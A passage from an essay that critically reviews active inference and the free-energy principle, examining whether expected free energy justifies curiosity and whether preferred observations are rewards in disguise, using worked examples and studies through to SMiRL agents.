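If the food switches arms with a probability of 0.1 each day, the animal has a reason to check the cue again, and that reason gets stronger the longer it waits. Another visit is worth 0.33 nats after one day and 0.67 nats after a week.

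The agent may also be able to discover more lasting facts, such as the bias of a coin. Each toss is partly random and partly informative. If the agent initially considers every bias equally likely, it expects to learn 0.19 nats about the bias from the first toss. After five heads in ten tosses it expects 0.04 from the next one, and after fifty in a hundred about 0.005. Active inference researchers call this kind of gain novelty. In their 2025 paper, Friston and colleagues add information gain about which of several candidate models is correct. Like the others, this gain shrinks as the agent learns, and it lets the agent choose observations as a scientist chooses experiments.

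The result for the lamp also depends on the animal's model. The animal learns nothing from the lamp because it treats the flashes as noise. If its model instead included the lamp's current colour as a hidden state worth knowing, every flash would yield 0.69 nats of information and the animal could watch it forever. Artificial agents driven by curiosity have become stuck in front of noise.

An agent can also explore without any preferences. The expected gain is an example of mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. An agent that maximized it would avoid both a silent room and one filled with noise, because neither reveals anything. Little and Sommer (2013) built agents on this idea in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*. Their agents always know where they are but have to learn where each action leads. For every possible action, an agent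 works out how much each outcome would change its model, then averages the changes, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is.

Little and Sommer tested several strategies in three kinds of simulated world. One was a maze of 36 rooms, with 30 hidden transporters that all sent the agent to the same place. There, an agent that always chose the most informative next action learned no faster than one that moved at random, because that action may lead away from a part of the maze where there is much more to learn. A strategy that planned several moves ahead consistently learned faster than earlier methods in all three worlds. Agents that explored more efficiently were also better at reaching goals the researchers set afterwards.

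This last result is good evidence that curiosity can benefit an agent before it has any particular use for what it learns. It also helps explain why curious animals would evolve. But the result doesn't depend on the agent minimizing surprisal, so it supports information-seeking as a way out of the dark room, not the claim that everything an agent does serves to reduce surprise.

### Surprise now, less surprise later

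Seth and colleagues tried to connect the two in 2020, in their reply to Sun and Firestone. They argue that minimizing surprise in the future requires "a curious, sensation-seeking agent in the present". To minimize prediction error over a long period, the agent must reduce its uncertainty about the world, because it can then better bring its sensations into line with its expectations. Leaving the dark room may increase prediction error for a while, but the agent makes up for this later.

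In their view, expected free energy expresses this trade-off mathematically, which makes the reply testable. As examples, they cite models that predict where people will look next and models of how an agent's beliefs become biased as it learns. They are more cautious about riding rollercoasters and reading poetry, which Sun and Firestone had mentioned. Asked whether their approach would explain these activities, they answer "In the details, perhaps not", but they do not count this as a failure because they regard the free-energy principle as a framework for producing hypotheses.

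Sun and Firestone reply that Seth and colleagues never specify how long the long term is. It could be a day, a lifetime or "the arc of our species". Suppose an agent accumulates 1 nat of surprisal for each hour it stays in the room. If it explores, it accumulates 4 nats in the first hour but learns enough to reduce every later hour to 0.9. Over a day, staying adds up to 24 nats and exploring to 24.7, so the agent should stay. Over a week, staying adds up to 168 and exploring to 154.3, so it should explore. A theorist who can choose the period after seeing what the agent does can explain either choice.

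The objection is fair, but researchers could answer it by estimating a person's horizon from one task and using it to predict that person's behaviour in another. Seth and colleagues do not propose this test, though they say that different versions of expected free energy make different predictions, which experiments could tell apart.

Sun and Firestone also give examples of behaviour that seems to have no long-term predictive benefit. People replay a favourite song even though they already know every note, and a terminally ill patient may take the trip they have always dreamed of. Sun and Firestone think Seth and colleagues have their priorities backwards in emphasizing eye movements and treating such behaviour as rare, because people leave dark rooms for art, adventure and kindness.

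The dying patient is a problem for Seth and colleagues' verbal argument, but not for the formula. An agent that minimizes G values information even on its last move, when it can no longer use it. In the table above, the animal heads for the cue although the scores cover only a single move. The formula could therefore explain why the patient would take the trip, and it could explain the song by a preference for hearing it. But these explanations would depend on the formula's terms for information and preferences, not on either activity reducing surprise in the long run.

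### Where the information term comes from

The reason G contains a term for information therefore matters. Seth and colleagues write that such terms "arise naturally" from the mathematics and are not "bolted on ad hoc". For the mathematics, they cite a paper by three of the letter's four authors. The September 2020 version of that paper reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

The usual argument for G is that an agent that minimizes free energy must expect to keep doing so, and will therefore choose policies that lead to low free energy in the future. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) object that G is not the free energy of the future. Variational free energy can be written as complexity minus accuracy, where complexity is the divergence of the agent's new belief from its old one. An agent that minimizes variational free energy explains what it observes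 while changing its beliefs as little as possible. If we average the same formula over future observations, the divergence becomes the expected information gain, but with a plus sign, so the agent should avoid learning.

There are two ways to build the T-maze animal's preferences into the free energy of the future, and neither gives the animal a reason to choose the cue. If the preferences apply to observations alone, as in the table, the free energy of the future equals the expected surprisal, which is 1.83 nats in all three places. If they instead replace the part of the model that links states to observations, the score is lowest at the starting point (1.83, against 2.20 in the arms and 2.53 at the cue), so the animal stays there.

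Millidge and colleagues prove that G is the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain, and conclude that the information term is "present by construction". They also find that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprisal, just as ordinary free energy is an upper bound on present surprisal. G, however, is usually lower than expected surprisal. At the cue, G is 1.14 and expected surprisal is 1.83, and this gap widens as the agent expects to learn more. The original reason for minimizing free energy was that it is an upper bound on surprisal, so that reason does not justify minimizing G.

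In *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, a commentary on the 2015 simulation, Ortega and Braun (2015) had already accepted that such terms can represent the value of information under certain conditions, but suggested that they can also represent the cost of processing it. A cost would make the agent less inclined to learn, as the plus sign does.

Millidge and colleagues want agents to keep exploring. They propose replacing G with the KL divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires, including hidden states as well as observations. This divergence contains the same information term as G, and they expect agents that minimize it to explore in the same way. But it also contains a term that attracts agents to unpredictable observations, and in our maze the two effects cancel exactly. The starting point, the arms and the cue all score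 1.14, so the animal has no reason to prefer informative signals to random ones.

### A derivation from physics

Friston and colleagues published another justification in 2023, which Da Costa (2023) adapts in a chapter of *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*. The aim is to find the most likely path of an organism when it and its surroundings follow a random equation of motion and are separated by a boundary of sensory and active states. At a coarse enough level of description, random fluctuations in the organism's own states become negligible, as they do for large bodies in classical mechanics. Its most likely path then minimizes expected free energy, even if its surroundings remain random.

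Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, notes that this derivation relies on a "precise agent" assumption, according to which future actions and observations have matching entropy. Some algebra shows why the assumption is needed. Let P be the probability with which an organism of a given kind takes a course of action a and encounters hidden states s and observations o. Then

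−ln P(a) = G(a) + E[−ln P(a|s,o)] − E[−ln P(o|s,a)],

where the averages are over what follows the action, and P(o,s) serves as the organism's preferences. The second term on the right measures how unpredictable the organism's actions are to someone who knows everything else, and the third does the same for its observations. If these two terms are equal, they cancel, and the organism is most likely to do whatever has the lowest G.

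A decisive animal in a noisy place does not satisfy this condition, because its observations are random but its actions are not. Wei considers it an open question whether real environments satisfy it. Even where they do, the preferences in this derivation are the states and observations that such organisms typically encounter, so the derivation would apply equally well to an organism that typically lived in the dark.

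Friston and colleagues still trace the form of G to this work. It is a more serious argument than the claim that G is just free energy extended into the future, and it explains how a term for information could appear without anyone adding it. But its result holds only for a class of physical systems, and someone who doubts that animals belong to that class has no reason to apply it to them.

### Curiosity as a prior belief

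More recent work keeps the formula for free energy but changes the agent's model. In *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2025) add epistemic priors to the model. One makes the agent favour plans that leave open which states it will reach. Another makes it favour states that produce unambiguous observations, by giving each state a weight of exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the observations there. In our maze, the cue would have a weight of 1, each arm 0.72 and the starting point 0.5. The animal in effect starts out believing that it will be somewhere informative, and acts accordingly.

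With these priors, ordinary free energy becomes the average G of the agent's plans plus a complexity term. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, prove a version of this result that also covers unknown parameters. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that are still learning how their world works.

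In this method, the priors depend on the beliefs that the agent is supposed to calculate from them. The 2025 paper deals with this circularity by starting from an uninformative guess and updating priors and beliefs in turn, and it acknowledges that the process may not converge. It tested agents with and without the priors in two simulated environments. In a grid with a short but risky route, the agents with the priors took a safer way round. In a small world where an agent has to find a key and open a door but can see only part of its surroundings, the agents with the priors searched more systematically.

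These experiments show that the priors work, and they also support Millidge and colleagues. If minimizing free energy were enough to make an agent curious, the agents without epistemic priors would have been curious too. In the 2026 paper, Nuijten and colleagues likewise describe the priors as necessary for the information-gathering that distinguishes active inference from other methods of planning by inference.

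The theorem also does not show that agents must have such priors. Wei mentions an older result in statistics, the complete class theorem. On one reading of it, for any choices and any reward function, there are prior beliefs that make those choices optimal. One could therefore find priors for an agent that always visits the cue, and others for an agent that never does. Like the optimistic predictions that were supposed to get a thirsty person out of the room, epistemic priors explain the behaviour once the agent has them, but not why it has them.

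### Would a reward-seeker read the cue?

An agent that cares only about reward also has a good reason to visit the cue. Suppose it earns one unit if it has food at the end of its second move. On average, it earns 0.5 by going straight to an arm and 0.9 by visiting the cue first and then following the signal. A planner that can compare rules such as "go wherever the signal points" will choose the cue without any bonus for curiosity. The difference of 0.4 is the value of the information, in a sense decision theorists have used since the 1960s.

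The standard calculation of G misses this difference because it compares fixed sequences of moves, such as "cue, then left". Judged by food alone, that sequence earns 0.5, the same as going left immediately. Wei calls this kind of planning open-loop because it doesn't account for the agent's ability to change its next move after the first observation. The bonus for information compensates by directing the agent to the cue for a reason unrelated to food. The agent can then use what it learns there to find the food.

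Wei makes this precise by comparing three agents. The first plans optimally for reward, taking into account everything it may learn. The second seeks the same reward but plans as if it will learn nothing, and the third minimizes G. All three can update their beliefs as they go. Wei proves an upper bound on how far each of the other two can fall short of the first, and the bound is lower for the third agent than for the second by an amount proportional to the information gain. In this sense, minimizing expected free energy approximates ordinary reward-maximizing planning.

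The proof needs strong assumptions. One is that every step yields an expected gain of at least 2 nats, which Wei adopts partly for mathematical convenience and describes as conservative. The cue in the T-maze yields only 0.69 nats, so the theorem does not cover the theory's standard example, although the simple calculation above does. The proof also assumes that the preferences are strong enough to keep information from distracting the agent.

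Such distraction can happen. Suppose the maze has a noticeboard that displays one of eight equally likely numbers, all unrelated to food. Reading it yields ln 8, or 2.08 nats, of information, three times as much as the cue. Suppose also that the animal's planning takes account of what it will learn before its second move. If it reads both the board and the cue, it gains 2.77 nats, compared with 0.69 if it reads the cue and follows it. Following the cue lowers the expected surprisal of the second move by 1.11 nats, which is less than the 2.08 nats of information the animal would give up. It therefore spends both moves reading and never enters an arm.

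The designer can prevent this by strengthening the animal's preferences. Multiplying their logarithms by 1.9 or more makes the animal read the cue and follow it to the food. Wei notes that in the limit of very strong preferences, the agent optimizes reward alone. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) finds that in this limit, for an agent that makes exact inferences and knows how its actions change the world, the standard scheme maximizes reward one step ahead but not further. A recursive scheme, in which the agent considers what it will believe after each observation, can maximize reward over longer periods.

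The T-maze therefore doesn't favour active inference over ordinary planning, because both kinds of agent visit the cue. A better test would use information that doesn't help the agent get food. An agent that minimizes G has a reason to read the noticeboard, or to leave a dark room in which it has everything it wants, whereas an agent that plans only for food has no reason to do either. People often do such things, but an ordinary planner with an added reward for information could explain this equally well.

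## The grid world: whether preferred observations are rewards under another name

A designer can give an ordinary reward-seeking planner a bonus for information, so curiosity alone does not set active inference apart. Its proponents make the bolder claim that their agents need no reward, because preferences, the other part of expected free energy, are prior beliefs about what the agent will observe. But if a preference distribution is only a reward function written as probabilities, an agent that leaves the dark room because it prefers light is leaving for a reward.

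### Four agents with the same goal

Torresan and colleagues gave agents in a three-by-three grid four different preference distributions and kept everything else the same. Every agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. An episode lasts five time steps, allowing four moves. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, only the six with two moves right and two down reach the goal. The agent always knows which square it is on, but it has to learn where each move leads. It also keeps no record of its moves and must infer them from the squares it has visited.

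A "hard" preference distribution puts nearly all the probability on a single square, while a "soft" one spreads it over several, with more on the squares closer to the goal. Some agents had one distribution for the whole episode, centred on the final goal. Others had a different distribution for every step, which together traced a route. The researchers ran ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

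| Preferences | A goal for every step | Only the final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | All ten agents succeed from the eighth episode on | Agents spend 14.2 percent of their time at the goal |
| Soft | Agents learn more slowly, and some still fail after the seventeenth episode | Agents spend 15 percent of their time at the goal |

An agent that never failed would spend 20 percent of its time at the goal, since it can arrive there only on the last of the five steps. The agents with only the final goal improved at first, did much worse around the fiftieth episode, and then quickly recovered. From then on, at least 60 percent of them succeeded in most episodes.

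The agents with a goal for every step succeeded but learned less about the grid, because they settled on one route and rarely found out what other moves would do.

This trade-off is familiar from training agents by reward, and Torresan and colleagues draw the parallel. A soft preference corresponds to a frequent reward, a hard preference to a rare one, and a goal for every step to what engineers call reward shaping. They conclude that choosing a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function".

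### Turning rewards into probabilities

The correspondence is exact for an agent that minimizes expected surprisal. If we define the reward for an observation as r(o) = ln p*(o), the agent's expected surprisal is the negative of its expected reward, so minimizing expected surprisal maximizes expected reward.

It also works in the other direction. Given any reward for each of a finite number of observations, we can define

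p*(o) = exp[r(o)] / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp[r(o)] over all the observations. Expected surprisal is then ln Z minus expected reward. Since Z is the same whatever the agent does, the agent ranks its options exactly as a reward-seeker would. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, give a more general version that covers rewards for whole courses of events, and describe this exchange as the foundation of active inference.

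Suppose that a designer who has never heard of active inference gives the agent with three possible lives a reward of 0 for an hour of darkness, 1.79 for a meal and 1.10 for a walk. The exponentials of these rewards are 1, 6 and 3, so Z is 10 and the preference distribution is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the same probabilities that the agent had before. Constant meals have an expected surprisal of 2.30 − 1.79, or 0.51, which also matches the earlier figure.

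Proponents of active inference accept that preferred observations and rewards are equivalent. Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston write in *Active Inference: Demystified and Compared* that the contrast between valuable states and preferred outcomes is in one sense "a false distinction", because one can interpret a reward function as the logarithm of a prior preference, and vice versa.

The researchers also tested this with agents that had to find a Frisbee on a frozen lake of nine squares. The Frisbee was on one of two squares and a hole in the ice was on the other. An agent scored 100 for reaching the Frisbee and had up to 15 moves. When the researchers rewarded the Frisbee and penalized the hole, a reinforcement learner that kept track of its uncertainty scored 99.77 on average and took 3.02 moves. An active inference agent with the corresponding preferences scored 99.52 and took 3.03. When they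 penalized the hole but gave no reward for the Frisbee, both agents scored zero. Because the hole could be on either square, each agent avoided both and wandered until its moves ran out.

In another experiment, Sajid and colleagues swapped the Frisbee and the hole from time to time. The active inference agent averaged 98.9 and the reinforcement learner 64.4. But the active inference agent's model already included both arrangements, so it could infer a swap from a single failure, while the reinforcement learner had to unlearn everything it had counted up. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a reinforcement learner with explicit beliefs about the arrangement might do as well. The gap therefore reflects the information each agent had about the lake and has little to do with preferences.

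### The score that favours the mixed life

Sajid and colleagues concede the equivalence but add that matching a distribution differs from maximizing reward. An agent that matches its preferences minimizes the KL divergence from them. Expected free energy reduces to this divergence when observations fully reveal the state of the world.

The three lives then come out as follows, in nats.

| Life | Average reward | Entropy of observations | KL divergence from the preferences |
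|---|---|---|---|
| Always dark | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Always meals | 1.79 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Darkness, meals and walks in the preferred proportions | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0 |

The numbers in each row add up to ln Z, or 2.30, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing the sum of reward and entropy, as in Schwartenbeck and colleagues' account of variety. The agent chooses the mixed life because it gains 0.90 nats of entropy and gives up only 0.39 nats of reward.

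Engineers already use a bonus of this kind in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where an agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable. This discourages the agent from committing too early to one way of acting. The bonus depends on the entropy of actions, while the divergence depends on the entropy of observations. If every action leads to its own observation, as in our example, the two entropies are equal and so are the two objectives. Sajid and colleagues also mention a reinforcement learning method that matches the states an agent visits to a target distribution.

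Matching still differs from maximizing a fixed reward. If each hour's reward depends only on what the agent observes in that hour, no choice of rewards would make it strictly prefer the mixed life to all three constant ones. More generally, Milosevic, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) state in *The Dually Flat Geometry of Planning as Inference* that including the entropy of the visited states in the objective, as active inference does, makes it nonlinear in how often the agent visits each state. The standard theory of reward then no longer covers that objective.

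They also show how to get back to the standard theory by solving a series of ordinary reward problems in which the reward changes with the agent's habits. In our example, an hour's current worth is its fixed reward minus the logarithm of the share of time the agent already spends that way. Suppose it spends 80 percent of its time on meals and 10 percent each on walks and darkness. Another meal is worth 2.01, another walk 3.40 and another hour of darkness 2.30, so it should walk more. At the preferred proportions, all three are worth 2.30 and the agent has no reason to change. Each activity is worth less the more the agent does it, which an economist would call diminishing marginal utility, a familiar property of rewards. The two kinds of agent therefore do differ, but both seek reward.

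### Variety, timetables and ignorance

An agent with these preferences will not necessarily mix its activities, because the standard calculation scores each future step separately. If the agent plans a timetable of meals, walks and dark hours in the right proportions, it knows what it will observe in each hour, so the entropy of every hour is zero. The timetable's average divergence is 0.90 nats an hour, and constant meals again score better.

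The agents with soft preferences and a goal for every step had a similar difficulty. Every move in the grid has a definite result, so once an agent has learned the grid, each plan puts it on one particular square at each step. No plan can match a preference spread over several squares. Torresan and colleagues found that these agents' plans that reached the goal scored hardly better than those that missed it.

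The agent's behavior becomes varied again if it chooses its plans at random, giving each a probability proportional to exp(−G), as is usual in active inference. For an agent that plans one hour ahead, G is 0.51 for a meal, 1.20 for a walk and 2.30 for darkness, so it chooses them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which is the mixed life. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, defends this randomness as part of the theory, because a full treatment also infers which plan to follow and keeps the entropy of that inference as high as the other constraints allow. But a maximum-entropy reinforcement learner with the same rewards would choose with the same probabilities.

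The entropy bonus can also favor plans that miss the goal. Torresan and colleagues found that the agents with only a final goal gave some of these plans better scores than plans that reached it. A simplified version of the grid shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent's preferences assign, at every step, a probability of 0.92 to the goal square and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. The agent compares a familiar route to the goal with an untried plan that, as far as it knows, could put it on any square at any step.

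| Plan | Total expected surprisal over four steps | Total entropy | Total KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar route to the goal | 13.90 | 0 | 13.90 |
| Untried plan | 16.41 | 8.79 | 7.62 |

An agent that minimizes the divergence prefers the untried plan to the familiar route that a reward-maximizing agent would take, because the formula treats the agent's ignorance of where it will end up in the same way as a real variety of outcomes. Torresan and colleagues attribute the occasional drops in performance to this effect. Their agents still reached the goal most of the time, because they added up the probabilities of all the plans that included each possible next move and took the move with the highest total, rather than simply following the best-scoring plan.

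Torresan and colleagues describe the effect both as an incorrect assignment of value and as an extra drive to explore. Both seem right. The agent learns something by trying the plan, and after enough trials the plan loses its appeal. But the attraction comes from the part of the score meant to represent the agent's preferences.

Another option is to keep the bonus and drop the reward. Kiefer discusses the maximum occupancy principle, on which agents seek only variety in their future actions and states, and value food because it lets them keep exploring. Such an agent would never settle in an unchanging dark room, although it would spend a third of its time in the dark if its only choices were darkness, meals and walks. These agents keep themselves alive in simulations, but Kiefer objects that they do so only because the simulations treat death as a state in which nothing ever happens again.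 A real animal's death increases disorder, so an agent that sought only variety should find death attractive unless something else made it maintain itself.

### When active inference maximizes reward

The same reward function can produce many preference distributions, because a designer can multiply all the rewards by a positive number β before turning them into probabilities. This scaling doesn't affect an agent that maximizes reward, but it changes the target of an agent that matches a distribution. With β = 1, our agent's preference distribution assigns 60 percent of its time to meals. With β = 2 the share is 78 percent, and with β = 5 it is 97 percent. As β grows without limit, the share approaches 100 percent, and matching the distribution becomes the same as maximizing reward.

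Da Costa and colleagues studied this limit in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2023). They show that the standard scheme reliably maximizes reward only one step ahead, but they also prove two more favourable results, which Rosas and colleagues summarize. If the agent can see the state of the world, the recursive scheme, which Friston and colleagues call sophisticated inference, maximizes reward over any finite number of steps. If it cannot, the action sequences with the lowest expected free energy still maximize reward among fixed sequences.

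These results are useful to engineers, who can apply active inference to a task with a known reward and be sure that it will not do something else entirely. They are less helpful as a defence against the charge that active inference just renames reward. The theorems show that active inference agrees with reward maximization when preferences are extremely strong, but in that limit matching and curiosity, the features that distinguish it from ordinary planning, no longer affect what the agent does.

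### A matrix for beliefs and a matrix for desires

Formulas that rank the same actions could still describe different kinds of mind. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston take this view in their textbook, which says that active inference replaces the notion of value with that of prior belief. Junker and colleagues quote this passage and think it misdescribes the models.

In the standard implementation, matrix A stores the probability of each observation in each state, matrix B stores how the agent's actions change the state, and C stores the preferred observations. Junker and colleagues' agent prefers red, but its world is entirely blue. As it explores, it updates A and comes to expect blue everywhere, but C does not change, so the agent still prefers red.

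Junker and colleagues argue that C functions as a desire in two respects. The agent uses C as the standard for choosing among policies, and it does not revise C when it learns more about the world. Researchers may call the contents of C "beliefs", but in this literature the word covers any probability distribution, whatever the agent does with it. Junker and colleagues instead classify C by its role in the agent's decisions.

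The separate matrix also answers an objection from Gershman and Daw, who argued in 2012 that, under the theory, a wolf should ignore a glut of deer because it doesn't usually have so much food. A modeller can now give "plenty of deer" a high probability in C and a low one in the wolf's model of the forest, and the wolf will hunt. But the number in C then represents how good plenty of deer would be for the wolf rather than how often the wolf encounters it, and Gershman and Daw thought the theory lacked such a measure of value.

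An agent's choices alone cannot show which part of its behavior comes from its beliefs and which from its desires. Rosas and colleagues describe a transformation, due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, that changes an agent's probabilities and rewards together without changing its choices. For example, a realist can take one unit of reward for certain or toss a fair coin for three units or nothing. The toss is worth 1.5 units on average, so the realist tosses. An optimist believes the coin has an 80 percent chance of winning, but values the three units at only 0.75 and the certain unit at 0.5. The optimist expects 0.6 from the toss and so also tosses. The same transformation, applied to any other gamble, gives the two agents the same preference.

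We can tell them apart by seeing how they learn. If both watch the coin come up heads half the time, the realist has nothing to revise, but an optimist who responds to evidence should lower the 80 percent and would then turn down the gamble. Junker and colleagues are therefore right to ask how an agent updates its preferences as well as how it acts on them. By this test, the standard models contain desires, because experience changes A and B but not C.

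Some proponents claim the free-energy principle shows that there are no goals or rewards, only systems that appear to predict their surroundings. Junker and colleagues distinguish two readings of the principle. On the first, it describes the mechanism inside every organism, and if that mechanism does not include desires, then desires do not exist. On the second, it only lets us describe organisms as if they minimized free energy, and they may work by any mechanism, including one that computes rewards. The equivalence between rewards and log probabilities supports the second reading, because a theorist can use it to redescribe a reward-seeker in terms of prior beliefs without changing the agent's mechanism.

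### A common currency for reward and information

Defenders also reply that active inference measures preferences and information in the same unit, the nat, so an agent can weigh a meal against a discovery without any further rule. Sajid and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, where a designer usually has to choose a number that weights curiosity against reward. They say that active inference has no such number, although they add that the precision of various priors "plays an analogous role".

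The addition concedes a good deal. Sajid and colleagues did not have to choose a weight for curiosity, but by choosing the strength of the preferences, they set how much information the agent would give up to satisfy them. In their main simulations, they gave the Frisbee a preference of 4 nats and the hole −4. The agent thus treated finding the Frisbee as about 3,000 times more probable than falling into the hole, and would have given up 8 nats of information to get the Frisbee instead of the hole. Had they chosen 1 and −1, it would have given up only 2.

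Both approaches have two adjustable parameters. Let u be a plan's expected reward, in the designer's units, and I the information. An active inference agent can choose the plan with probability proportional to exp[γ(cu + I)], where c is the strength of its preferences and γ determines how consistently it picks the best plan. A reinforcement learner with a bonus for information can choose it with probability proportional to exp[(u + wI)/τ], where w is the weight of the bonus and τ sets the amount of randomness. If γ = w/τ and c = 1/w, the two agents behave identically.

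Sajid and colleagues point out that an active inference agent can infer γ as it goes along, but the designer must still choose c. One advantage of the common currency is that active inference specifies which quantity counts as information, while reinforcement learners have used many different bonuses, such as the error in an agent's predictions. An experimenter could therefore test the theory by estimating γ and c from some of a person's choices and predicting others. But this would test a theory about curiosity, and its success would not show that the person had no rewards.

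Sajid and colleagues also see a clear difference between the two approaches when agents have no preferences. An agent that seeks only reward has no reason to act when there is none, whereas their active inference agents explored the lake efficiently and did not revisit squares until they had seen the others. This is an advantage over plain reinforcement learning. But once such an agent knows the lake, its behaviour no longer has a purpose, and it ends up at the Frisbee about as often as in the hole.

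### Preferences that an agent learns for itself

The other reply is that an agent can learn its preferences, so nobody needs to supply a reward. Sajid and colleagues started agents with a flat preference distribution and had them count the outcomes they observed. The more often an agent had observed an outcome, the more it preferred it. Agents that kept finding the Frisbee came to seek it, while those that kept falling into the hole came to prefer the hole. When the agents were also learning about the lake, they explored it at first, but after five episodes they went straight to the hole.

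A single fall into the hole can make an agent prefer it, just as being locked in a dark room made the earlier agent expect darkness. The agent cannot get out, so it keeps counting observations of the hole until the episode ends. If it starts with a count of one each for open ice, the hole and the Frisbee, and spends twelve of its fifteen steps in the hole, its preference for the hole rises from 0.33 to 0.72.

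Sajid and colleagues count the hole-seeking agent as a success, even if it disappoints the game's designer, because it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps to it. They say that an active inference agent's ultimate goal is to keep its form and persist over time. But in the game they started from, an episode ends when the agent falls into the hole, and the agent persists only because the researchers put it back on the ice.

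An agent that learns its preferences need not end up in the dark if nothing traps it there. Suppose an agent can have darkness, a meal or a walk whenever it likes. It starts with a count of one for each. Every hour it chooses at random, in proportion to the counts, and adds one to the count for its choice. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. It has no general tendency towards darkness, but each choice makes the same choice more likely later, and the proportions eventually settle at values that depend on chance. In the long run, one agent in four spends more than half its time in the dark. If the agents start with counts of one for darkness, six for meals and three for walks, the figure is about one in 500.

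Preferences learned in this way therefore drift towards whatever is familiar, so an agent that is kept in the dark, or ends up there by bad luck, comes to prefer darkness. Training in well-chosen surroundings protects against this, as it did for the mountain car. Torresan and colleagues also cite work in which agents learn their preferences from experts. In both cases, someone who already has the right preferences selects the agent's experience.

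Junker and colleagues also object that people do not learn what they like by counting their past choices. In their example, the agent lives in an Italian village with one restaurant, where it orders at random and keeps a tally. It notices that it has chosen spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it begins to order spaghetti more. Eventually it concludes that it is the sort of creature that enjoys spaghetti, and it eats nothing else for the rest of its life. A person can decide after one bite that a dish is awful, and does not have to be hurt repeatedly to find out whether they like pain.

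They also argue that this way of learning removes the distinction that made the red-and-blue agent possible. If the same evidence updates both C and the agent's picture of the world, the agent will come to want what it expects. An agent that preferred red but only ever saw blue would slowly come to prefer blue. If C instead changes in response to something else, such as how the food tasted, the agent's desires can stay different from its beliefs. Junker and colleagues think that a theory of value learning needs this second kind of rule. They add that reinforcement learning already has one, and that only the wish to explain everything by prior beliefs and Bayesian updating prevents active inference from borrowing it.

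This seems to me the point on which the reply fails as a way of doing without reward.

An agent that learns its preferences by counting its observations needs no reward, but it may learn to prefer a hole. If it learns them from taste or pain instead, it has a reward signal, even if the theorist calls it something else.

### Doing without a separate distribution

These critics assume that an agent's preferences are specified independently of its model of the world. Many simulations do specify them this way, but Kiefer says that this is "not a deep feature of active inference". *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) describes an alternative in which the agent compares what it expects to happen if it takes a certain action with what it expects when it does not yet know which action it will take. The second expectation is an average over all the actions open to the agent, and it serves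 as the agent's preference distribution. The same model therefore supplies both predictions and preferences, so the agent has no matrix C, which is what Junker and colleagues call a desire.

If the model is accurate, however, the agent prefers whatever its usual behaviour brings about. In a world where everything is blue, it expects blue no matter what it does, so it can no longer prefer red. The problem of Gershman and Daw's wolf also returns, because a glut of deer is as improbable under the averaged model as it is in the forest.

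Suppose an agent knows the layout of the grid world, considers all 256 sequences of four moves equally likely, and stays where it is when it walks into a wall. Six of the sequences end at the goal and 60 end in the starting corner, more than on any other square. The averaged model therefore gives the goal a probability of 0.02 and the starting corner 0.23. If the agent uses these probabilities as its preferences, its surprisal is 3.75 nats at the goal and 1.45 nats in the starting corner, so it does best to stay in the corner.

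A defender can avoid this by denying that the model has to be accurate. The 2024 paper allows a user to write goals into an agent's world model, and Kiefer notes that active inference usually treats the model as fixed while the agent is acting, though it may change over longer periods. Evolution could have given an animal a model that overstates how probable food and daylight are in its surroundings. But the animal also has to learn how probable they really are, or it will look for food in the wrong places. It then needs one set of probabilities that experience can change and another that experience cannot change, and the second set is again a preference distribution.

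## Artificial agents trained to reduce surprise

An agent that takes its preferences from its own model of the world tends to want whatever usually happens. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) deliberately built such agents in *SMiRL* ("surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"). In the main experiments, the agents received a reward only for reaching states that resembled those they had already seen, which is close to the objective critics had in mind when they imagined the dark room.

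### A reward for the familiar

A SMiRL agent begins each episode with an empty record. At every step it adds the state it has reached and refits a simple probability distribution p to the whole record. Its reward for reaching the next state s is ln p(s), the surprisal of s with the sign reversed. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total reward over the episode. The reward for a given state changes as the record grows, so the agent also receives the current parameters of p and the number of steps so far.

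In Tetris, a player arranges falling pieces and clears a row by filling it. Berseth and colleagues used a small board of 40 squares, and p gave each square its own probability of being full, based on how often it had been full earlier in the episode. Suppose every square has been full a tenth of the time. The reward is then −4.2 for an empty board and −26.2 for a board with ten full squares.

The record works much like that of the agent locked in the dark room, which came to expect darkness. But a SMiRL agent can plan ahead and put up with unfamiliar states if they lead to stable ones. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter. Building it brings many new experiences, but conditions inside hardly vary afterwards. Sun and Firestone had objected that theorists who appeal to long-term surprise never specify how long the long term is. For these agents it is one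 episode, which lasted 500 steps in training for Tetris and Doom.

### Skill in disruptive surroundings

A full Tetris board would be as predictable as an empty one if it stayed full, but new pieces keep falling. The agent can keep the board looking the same only by clearing rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, it played almost perfectly and no longer lost, doing as well as an agent that the researchers had rewarded directly for not losing. Two novelty-seeking agents got worse as they trained because they made increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them.

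In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the player. An explosion changes the picture abruptly, so the SMiRL agent learned to dodge the fireballs. A simulated two-legged robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it.

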